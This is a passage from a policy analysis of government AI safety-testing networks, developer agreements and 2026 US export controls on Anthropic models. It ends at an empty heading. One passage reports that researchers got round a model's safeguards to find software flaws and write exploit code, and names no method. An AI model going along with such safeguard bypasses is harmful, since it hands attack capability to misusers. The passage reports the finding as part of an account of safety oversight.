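In the statement, the ministers agreed to stay in regular contact, with a ministry on each side coordinating the work. The statement sets no schedule for tests or procedure for reporting incidents. It creates no legal rights or obligations, and any cooperation depends on each side's laws, policies and available resources. It gives Norway, which is outside Five Eyes, a named route to British cyber expertise but no equivalent of the intelligence channels available to Canada.

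### Counting the ties

Counting each pair once gives nine ties among nine governments.

| Government | Ties | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5 | United States, Canada, Singapore, Australia, Norway |
| United States | 3 | United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea |
| Canada | 2 | United Kingdom, South Korea |
| Singapore | 2 | United Kingdom, EU |
| South Korea | 2 | United States, Canada |
| Australia | 1 | United Kingdom |
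| EU | 1 | Singapore |
| Japan | 1 | United States |
| Norway | 1 | United Kingdom |

Freeman's centralisation score is 0.48, about halfway between a network whose members all have the same number of ties (0) and a star (1). The gaps between Britain's five ties and each government's total add up to 27, and dividing that by 56, the sum for a star of nine members, gives the score.

Networks of several different shapes can score near one half, including a network with two hubs. If two hubs were linked to each other and divided the seven other governments between them, four to one and three to the other, the score would be 0.52. The actual network resembles this pattern but is less tidy.

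### An American hub, a British hub, or both?

The case for a single American hub is weak judging by the number of ties alone. The United States has three of the nine, and none of the three new pairs in 2026 includes it. The US and the UK had three ties each at the end of 2025, and the UK then added Australia and Norway. Kratsios's preference for bilateral deals fits a hub-and-spoke strategy, but the resulting agreements focus more on exports and standards than on sharing test results.

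If the United States were removed from the network, Japan would lose its only tie, but the other seven governments would still form one connected group. Without the UK, Australia and Norway would have no ties, and the rest would split into two groups, one of Singapore and the EU and the other of the United States, Japan, South Korea and Canada.

The work of Britain's institute also helps explain the country's position, because it gives governments that want to set up their own tests good reason to approach Britain first. Marta Granados Hernández, in an essay for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, points out that UK AISI was the only body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos to judge its safety. She adds that the institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models and publishes its methods on an open platform. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall,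 said in April 2026 that many countries wanted to learn from this work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

Granados Hernández also acknowledges that the institute cannot impose decisions on companies or governments, and that specialist organisations know more about some risks. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up the institute, doubts that any single evaluator could set global standards.

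Bradley called the partnership with the US government "very robust" because of Five Eyes. Later reporting makes that judgement look optimistic. According to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the Trump administration asked American developers not to give UK AISI new models before release, then reversed the request. If that report is right, Britain's value as a hub depends partly on American consent. If Britain lost early access, its partners could receive much less from it even with all their agreements still in place.

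Two hubs with different functions therefore fit the record better than one. Britain has most of the ties that concern evaluation, while the United States has fewer ties but more influence over the models that everyone wants to evaluate. No other government in the table has a tie to both. Canada and South Korea partly bridge that divide. Their institutes agreed to exchange information on risks, tools and evaluations and to consult regularly, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026). If the US–UK tie broke, information could still pass between the two groups through Ottawa and Seoul, provided that both were willing to share it.

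Governments have more ties to one another when multilateral cooperation is included. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They include every government in the table except Norway, plus France and Kenya. The table contains eight of the 45 possible pairs of members. Counting shared membership as a tie would connect every pair and reduce the group's centralisation to 0.

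The members share only a limited amount with one another. At their July 2026 meeting in Seoul, they compared evaluation tools, discussed the difficulties of testing AI agents and completed their first guidance on best practice. A new institute can learn a lot about how to run a test from such exchanges, but it may still need a partner with access to find out how an unreleased model performed.

Agreements missing from this count could change the ranking. If three more American ties were found and no more British ones, the United States would lead six to five. Each additional tie between two of the other governments would lower the score by about 0.04, as long as neither ended up with more ties than Britain.

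### Leaving out the vague agreements

The result also depends on how firm a promise must be to count. The next table includes all nine governments, even when a stricter rule leaves some without ties, so that the scores remain comparable.

| Which pairs count | Ties | UK | US | Centralisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 9 | 5 | 3 | 0.48 |
| All except UK–Norway | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0.36 |
| Also excluding US–Japan and US–South Korea | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0.43 |
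| Only those that promise joint tests of models | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.09 |

Excluding the Norwegian statement, because its ministers only agreed to explore cooperation, narrows Britain's lead to one. Excluding the American deals with Japan and South Korea as well, because they concentrate on measurement and standards, leaves Britain as the only hub. Requiring a promise of joint tests removes the hub altogether. The two remaining pairs, US–UK and Singapore–EU, have no member in common. Even the US–UK promise was for "at least one" exercise, so a single test would fulfil it. (Counting Singapore and the UK's plan to develop testing frameworks together would join the two pairs in a chain and raise the score to 0.21.)

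Any such sorting is biased by what has been published. Norway's agreement looks weak partly because its full text is public, while readers know Australia's through a press release. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* promises that the institutes "will work together", but the signed memorandum may be more cautious. The announcement of the 2024 US–UK agreement gives some reason to suspect this. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* promised that the countries would share "vital information" about models' capabilities and risks, but omitted the limits set by national law and contracts that appear in the British summary.

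Among the known agreements, Britain's lead is therefore fairly secure for exchanges of information and expertise. Governments have signed too few promises of joint testing to establish a hub of any kind for it.

### Does Pax Silica reach model testing?

On 15 November 2026, three days after the Norwegian signing, the United States and nine other countries adopted the San Francisco Declaration under Pax Silica, the American initiative on AI supply chains. The other signatories were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the UK, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks*. Anews reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would probably sign soon afterwards.

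The signatories agreed to protect technologies whose "theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by hostile actors" would give those actors a significant military or intelligence advantage, and to set up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security. None of the reported terms provides for testing a model, sharing an evaluation or reporting an incident, so signing would give a country no right to see what CAISI or UK AISI had found. The declaration therefore does not belong in the count. Its ten signatories form 45 pairs, and adding the 40 not already counted would make the testing network look far denser than it is.

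The declaration could still affect testing indirectly. The National reported that it covers the software, knowledge and other inputs used to produce sensitive technologies. Interpreted broadly, that might include an unreleased model or a detailed account of how to defeat its safeguards. Signatories that interpret it this way could become more careful about sharing such material with non-signatories. Canada and Norway, two of Britain's five partners, were not among the ten that signed in San Francisco.

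## Agreements between developers and governments: is there a dominant developer?

Britain's value to other governments depends partly on its institute's access to frontier models, which companies provide. At least five developers have agreements with governments on safety testing or evaluation: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Their confirmed partners are the United States, the UK, Japan and Australia. Anthropic has agreements with all four and OpenAI with three, so no developer has far more partners than all the others. But the United States has agreements with all five developers, all of them American-owned.

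### The American agreements

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum that gave the US institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The companies also agreed to joint research with the institute on measuring and reducing models' risks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding. According to NIST, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies "in close collaboration with" its British counterpart, so at least some of what it learned would presumably have reached the British government.

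By May 2026 CAISI had renegotiated these agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's strategy. NIST announced the change without naming the companies, but MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies them as OpenAI and Anthropic. The announcement does not mention the British institute. CAISI may still share results with Britain under the two governments' 2024 memorandum, but outsiders cannot assume that the plan for joint feedback survived the renegotiation.

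On the same day, 5 May, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They provide for tests before release, further assessment afterwards and research on AI security. Evaluators from other federal agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts that CAISI convenes. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which probably makes the results harder to share with foreign partners, who would need clearance to see them.

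In May, NIST reported that CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations, some before release and some after. Many were on models with reduced or removed safeguards. NIST did not break the total down by developer, so CAISI may have tested one company's models far more often than another's. The total also predates any work under the three new agreements.

Microsoft's agreement is partly about building better tests. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes joint work with NIST on adversarial assessments, in which testers look for ways to misuse a model or make it fail. Microsoft and NIST will develop shared datasets and procedures so that other testers can reproduce the results.

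CAISI has agreements with all five developers, but it is fragile. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. In November it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, including its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Two former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If CAISI no longer publishes, foreign institutes must rely on what it chooses to tell them privately.

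The US government has a second route to the models. Under the June 2026 executive order, it asks developers for up to 30 days' access to the most capable models before their release to selected "trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, sets and applies the standard for which models qualify, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The administration had settled the details of its tests for hacking ability by early August (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Neither the government nor a company has to publish the results or even disclose that a review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. CAISI's list of partners may therefore miss much of the American testing.

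This route is also voluntary, as is the White House accord that leading developers signed in September, which carries no penalties (PYMNTS, *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*). At least on paper, the US government also needs the developers' consent to test their unreleased models.

### Britain has access but no right to it

The British government signed memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December, all through the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Only the Google DeepMind memorandum provides for access to models. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) gives UK AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models, without specifying whether this means access before release or to versions without safeguards. On the same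 day, Google DeepMind announced a further memorandum with UK AISI itself, for research into the foundations of AI safety (Isaac and Larter, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, 2025).

The other two agreements are vaguer. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with UK AISI. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) has only one clause on the institute. It continues the company's research with the institute on capabilities and security risks. Britain and Anthropic count as a pair because of this existing research partnership.

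Microsoft announced its British and American partnerships on the same day. The UK AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes research on evaluating dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them, and on how conversational AI systems interact with people in sensitive situations.

UK AISI does more testing than these documents suggest. Developers give it models before release under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, and in October 2026 it was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that in July the institute tested agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute's working relationship with a company evidently matters more than the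 wording of a memorandum.

UK AISI also depends on developers' cooperation. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a parliamentary committee found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records the government's reply that it would give the institute a statutory basis and bring forward binding rules for the most powerful models. Yet in November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the "lack of statutory powers for model access" among the gaps in British policy.

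The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended the voluntary system in August but did not rule out legislation. He announced further plans in October. Nuala Polo of the institute told ITPro that they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

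A British law would help if a company preferred not to cooperate, but much less if the company's own government objected. In September, the White House reportedly did object, asking OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers. Narayan himself said that a country reliant on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Japan and Australia

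Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) has signed memoranda with two developers. Its October 2025 memorandum with Anthropic covers exchanging information and good practice on how companies evaluate their models (Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025)). Under the looser May 2026 memorandum with OpenAI, the two organisations will "explore opportunities for cooperation" on evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity (Japan AISI's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。* (2026)). Neither summary includes a provision for Japanese evaluators to test a model.

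Anthropic's announcement of its agreement with Australia promises more than the agreement itself. In the text that the Australian Government (2026) published, the parties intend to hold "technical exchanges and collaborations" with bodies including Australia's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic announced that it would share findings on new capabilities and risks and take part in joint safety evaluations. GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026) adds that this mirrors the company's arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes. The general aim is the same, but Australia's signed text is much weaker than the American agreements and does not promise access to an unreleased model.

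The text allows the parties to make separate arrangements for particular areas of work, so a joint test could go ahead under a later document, which they might not publish.

### Counting the developers' ties

The table below pairs a developer with a government only if one of them has announced an agreement between the developer and the government's AI institute that covers safety testing, evaluation or research. Each pair counts once, and its year is that of the first agreement described above.

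| Developer | US | UK | Japan | Australia | Partner governments | Share of all ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 | 2026 | 4 | 33% |
| OpenAI | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | – | 3 | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 2026 | 2025 | – | – | 2 | 17% |
| Microsoft | 2026 | 2026 | – | – | 2 | 17% |
| xAI | 2026 | – | – | – | 1 | 8% |
| **All** | **5** | **4** | **2** | **1** | **12** | **100%** |

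Economists measure how far a few firms dominate a market with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of their shares. It suits this layer better than Freeman's centralisation score. Here it gives

$$H = \frac{4^2 + 3^2 + 2^2 + 2^2 + 1^2}{12^2} = \frac{34}{144} \approx 0.24$$

Five developers with equal shares would score 0.20, and a single developer with every tie would score 1. The ties are therefore spread almost evenly. If Anthropic ended all its agreements, Australia would lose its only partner, but the other three governments would each keep at least one.

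If the ties are instead counted by which government has authority over the companies, all 12 belong to the United States and the index is 1. Seven of them connect an American company to a foreign institute. An order like the one against Anthropic in June 2026 could interrupt all seven at once if it covered every developer.

The structure is therefore better described as several developers within reach of one government than as one dominant developer. The US government has shown that it can stop a company from serving foreigners, but its own early access to models still depends on voluntary agreements. It may therefore be better able to keep British testers from an unreleased model than to require access for its own testers.

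Anthropic's lead is also fragile. One more confirmed partner would bring OpenAI level and two would put it ahead, and either company may have agreements that are missing here. The lead vanishes altogether under a stricter rule that counts only agreements whose text or announcement provides for testing or access to models. Eight pairs remain: all five American ones, Britain's with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and Australia's with Anthropic. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft then have two each, and OpenAI and xAI one each. (This rule understates Britain's position, because UK AISI tests Anthropic's and OpenAI's models without any such promise in their memoranda.)

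### Is Google DeepMind British?

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and its British co-founder, Demis Hassabis, signed the December 2025 memorandum. If any leading developer could give Britain access independently of Washington, it would be this one. But the company named in the memorandum is Google LLC, of Mountain View, California, and the Indian Express describes Britain as having no major AI developers.

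If the United States restricts access to Google DeepMind's models, the company's American ownership matters more than its London headquarters, because Google's parent company would have to obey. But an order that kept a model from all foreign nationals would also shut out many of the researchers who built it, so restricting Google DeepMind would harm American interests more than restricting a company whose staff are mostly American. The British government could also apply its own laws to the company's offices and employees in Britain, although neither this power nor the company's reliance on foreign researchers gives UK AISI a right to test Gemini.

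Mistral, in France, and Cohere, in Canada, are better candidates for a tie outside American control. Neither is in the table, but it lists only confirmed agreements, so either company may still have one. An agreement to use their products would not count. If Canada's institute had a testing agreement with Cohere, the American-owned share of ties would fall from 100 to 92 per cent. Though this drop is small, the agreement would be useful because Canada's evaluators could practise on a model that the American government would find harder to withdraw, although they would not learn what the latest American model could do.

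Another reason Chinese developers are missing is that several release open-weight models, which foreign institutes can test without an agreement. Without one, however, the institutes would not learn how a developer trained its model or see the next model before its release. An agreement could provide both, but it would expose the partner government to Beijing's decisions, much as an agreement with OpenAI exposes it to Washington's.

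### What the developers and governments promised each other

Full texts are available for the three British memoranda and the Australian one.

| Memorandum | Duration | Testing terms | Commercial terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK–Anthropic, Feb 2025 | Not stated | Continued research with UK AISI | AI in public services; tools for start-ups and universities |
| UK–OpenAI, Jul 2025 | Not stated | Possible new information-sharing programme | AI across government; possible role in data-centre zones |
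| UK–Google DeepMind, Dec 2025 | 36 months | Priority technical access for UK AISI | A possible Gemini offer for departments; a Gemini version for England's curriculum |
| Australia–Anthropic, Apr 2026 | Not stated | Technical exchanges with Australia's institute | Infrastructure planning; AI in the public service |

None of the four agreements is legally binding or has an exit clause. Google DeepMind's does have a fixed term, so both sides must decide by a set date whether to renew it.

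The texts also contain no terms on publishing test results or passing them to another country. If UK AISI found a serious flaw in a Gemini model, the memorandum would not determine whether the institute could warn Canada. That would depend on a separate confidentiality agreement or on the company. For a government that relies on Britain as its hub, this is a bigger gap than the missing exit clauses.

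All four memoranda combine safety research with commercial plans. OpenAI would look for ways to help build British data centres and deploy its models across government. Anthropic would help Australia forecast its infrastructure needs, with the aim of making the country a "trusted regional hub". The Google DeepMind memorandum commits the company to supporting the US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal, part of which promotes both countries' AI exports.

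Some of the commercial plans have produced results. Anthropic describes a Claude-based assistant for the GOV.UK website as one of the first major outcomes of its work with the British government since the memorandum. The government was already using an OpenAI model in a tool that sorts responses to public consultations when it announced its agreement with OpenAI, according to DSIT's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*.

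These terms may help explain why a developer signs with a government whose institute has little testing expertise to offer. In the connections model, they raise the benefit of the tie above its cost. They also make the government both a tester and a customer, which could help or hinder testing. A ministry that runs its services on a model has good reason to want it tested thoroughly, but it also has more to lose from a dispute with the supplier over the results.

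The memoranda are meant to keep the two roles separate. Under their terms, signing gives Google DeepMind no advantage in British procurement and Anthropic no preferential treatment in Australian contracts, grants or regulatory decisions. Nothing in the record suggests that either government awarded contracts in exchange for access to models. But the clauses cover only formal decisions, so they could not stop an official from delaying an awkward report while a data-centre project was under discussion.

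The American announcements contain no comparable commercial terms, but they do link testing to national advantage. One declared purpose of the 2026 agreements is to give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". The government therefore has reason not to share test results that help it judge its lead over other countries.

### The EU can demand access

In the European Union, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model without an agreement with its developer. Article 92 of the AI Act allows this if the documents the Office has obtained are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying with the law, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access through an API, the connection that other software uses to send requests to a model, or by further technical means, including source code. Under Article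 101, a provider that fails to give access can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The law applies to foreign companies that put their models on the EU market, so the Commission's power depends on the size of that market. This power gives the Commission an advantage over UK AISI when a company does not want to cooperate. The advantage is weaker when the company is willing to stay out of Europe, or when its own government tells it to. The law is also a poor substitute for pre-deployment testing, since a developer can keep a new model off the European market while American evaluators examine it.

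The power to fine these providers took effect only on 2 August 2026, so it is too early to judge how the Commission will use it. The power alone is not evidence that the AI Office has compelled access to any model. RUSI reported in June that developers were reluctant to open their models to a regulator, which suggests that the first formal demand could lead to a dispute over how much access is enough.

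Unlike the British and Australian memoranda, the Act has a rule on onward sharing. Article 78 allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities in other countries if they have an arrangement that adequately protects it. UK AISI and Singapore's institute are not regulators, so they might not qualify, even though Singapore already has an agreement with the AI Office on joint testing. A smaller state that wanted the Commission's confidential findings might first have to decide which of its regulators would receive them.

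## Two access cut-offs in 2026 and what they reveal

The American order to Anthropic in June 2026 stopped people from using two models, while the White House's request about UK AISI, reported that September, kept that government institute from testing models before their release. Each restriction lasted only weeks, although the only evidence that the second ended is a single newspaper report.

### Mythos before the order

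Anthropic itself set the first limits on Mythos. It withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of what the model could do in a cyber-attack, and gave it to selected organisations, mostly for finding and fixing software flaws. The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI* reported that the US National Security Agency was already using it while the White House was still discussing a review process for new models. UK AISI had tested it. But Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reported that no European bank had it by mid-June, and that the European Union was still asking for access to study it.

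A European bank that lacked access to Mythos that spring could therefore attribute this to a company's choice of partners. After June, it became much harder to tell whether the company or the government was deciding who got access.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against use in cyber-attacks, went to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of cyber defenders in Project Glasswing. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*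 (2026). The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company understood that the government had learned of a way round the model's safeguards. Anthropic later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic disputed that this was serious. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) described tests in which weaker models found the same vulnerabilities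 and every model tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration.

Officials remembered the dispute differently. One told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House’s export controls on Anthropic*. Most of the technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the flaw was minor. The company also reports that CAISI tested the safeguards before and after Anthropic improved them, and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testing body did not share the alarm that led to the order, at least by the end of June.

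### Is using a model an export?

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for something. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations allow the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

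The second ground fits the order badly, because the order applied to Canadians and Britons as much as to Russians. Both grounds also depend on treating access to a model as an export. Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet sends a question and gets an answer but never receives the model. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under the controls, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power.

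The department's best argument is probably that giving access amounts to giving away the technology, because a rival could send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed. The rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States exempts compiled software, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make answering a question an export.

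A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the controls a week later without conceding the point, and Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported that the department retained the power to cut off access again. Doubts about the controls' legal basis offer a foreign government limited reassurance, because the models became unavailable within hours and a court would have needed much longer to rule.

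### Britain's request and the talks at Evian

The British government spent the following weekend asking the White House for an exemption. An anonymous source close to President Trump told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that officials had indicated any relaxation would probably apply to all countries. Britain got no separate exemption before the order ended.

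G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. Delegates, mainly in talks with Lutnick at the opening dinner, discussed a scheme to exempt a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. Diplomats told Reuters that these partners might be countries or companies. If a country qualified, its government might decide which of its hospitals and banks got access, but if companies qualified one by one, the US government could keep that decision for itself.

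President Macron then led talks with the other leaders and the heads of the AI companies on how such a scheme might work, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The European case was mostly about shared interests. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, pointed out that European and American financial systems were interconnected, The National reported. A flaw that a European bank could not find and repair might therefore also hurt American banks. By contrast, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that "nobody's done anything wrong in this situation" but that countries would be wrong not to diversify afterwards, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026).

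The summit produced no public list of trusted partners. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that the leaders agreed to share data, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing models. The agreement could help institutes compare their results, but it gave nobody access to Fable 5.

The phrase "trusted partners" next appeared, with a narrower meaning, in a second letter from Lutnick on 26 June. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that he allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 and describes them as major American firms and government agencies. Their foreign employees could use it too, as could Anthropic's. A British engineer at an American power company might therefore have had access while the British government did not.

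### The lifting of the order

Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June, citing his department's evaluation of the remaining "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach people who should not have them (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time.

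The order had lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned more slowly. As of 30 June, Anthropic had restored it only to a set of American organisations and was still "coordinating" with the government on its other partners, domestic and foreign. The European Commission was still seeking Mythos through Glasswing that week, although it already had a specialised OpenAI model for cyber defence. Lifting the legal restriction therefore did not give foreign defenders the same access as American ones.

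Anthropic also promised the US government more than before. Designated agencies would get expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, early copies of its threat reports, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. Anthropic would also provide computing power and staff to support their tests. The company presented this as an extension of nearly two years of joint work, so it may have agreed to some of it even without the order. The published commitments contained nothing similar for foreign institutes.

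Foreign users probably lost little in the short term. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it, and most could presumably go back to whatever they had used the week before. The Next Web, however, described British hospitals, banks and researchers that had built the model into their work and then lost access. The longer-term worry is more convincing. Key (2026) argued in *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that if such blocks became frequent, British companies building on American models would always be a step behind their American rivals.

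### Who chooses the partners?

At about the time of the June order, the White House made a similar request of OpenAI. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 first to a small set of government-approved partners. Nobody lost access, since the model was not yet out, but foreign users again had to wait on an American decision. The administration's dislike of Anthropic may therefore not fully explain the June order, though Trump had called the company "radical left" and the Department of War had stopped working with it months earlier.

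In July, CNBC reported that the government was now deciding which organisations could join Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent programme. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) says CNBC relied on two people familiar with the matter. The White House denied the report. According to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*, an official said that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

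The June letters support CNBC's account for Mythos 5, since the government did approve the first organisations to get that model back. For later models, the account relies on anonymous sources and is contradicted by an official denial. The two accounts may also conflict less than they seem to, because after the June order a company might well ask officials to review its list of partners without being ordered to.

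In August, TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that the White House planned to limit its security review to models that their developers kept under tight control. Open-weight models would be exempt, which makes them the obvious fallback for anyone who fears another order. Anthropic's tests suggest that Kimi K2.7 could have done the task in Amazon's report. If Anthropic is right that no other model was as good as Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, Kimi K2.7 would not have matched it on harder tasks.

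### The dispute over UK AISI

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI. The company said it was limiting the model to "a set of U.S. organizations" and working with the US government to widen access. Later that month the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that it lacked access to the model. He added that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

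An apparent explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the institute until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a senior administration official and one other person, according to Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, as Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported. The request is therefore well sourced for a private communication, though its date is unknown.

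Without that date, outsiders cannot be sure that the request was why the institute missed Mythos 5.1. Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have complied. It is also unclear how many other models the institute missed. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took the request to cover these models too, but neither company had confirmed this.

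The request had no stated penalty, but it left the two companies with an awkward choice, which enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* relays from Politico. They could withhold their models from one of the best-resourced government testers in the world or risk annoying the White House. After June, Anthropic at least had good reason to take that risk seriously.

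On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times said representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters about the report. By 17 November Cavanaugh and Camilleri had stated as fact that access "was restored after 17 days", but they cited the Telegraph, so their article is not separate confirmation.

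### What the 17 days count

The figure fits the interval between the two newspaper reports. It does not measure how long the institute went without a model.

| Counting from | Date | Days to 11 October |
|---|---|---|
| Release of Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 40 |
| Launch of Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | 19 |
| Politico's report | 24 September | 17 |

Forty days is the better figure for Anthropic's newest Mythos model, if the request did cause the gap. The period may have been shorter for OpenAI's models, because the institute had received GPT-6 Astra. The end date is also uncertain. The Telegraph reported that developers could now share models without displeasing the administration, but the institute may have received its next model that day or weeks later.

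### The American reasons and the British reply

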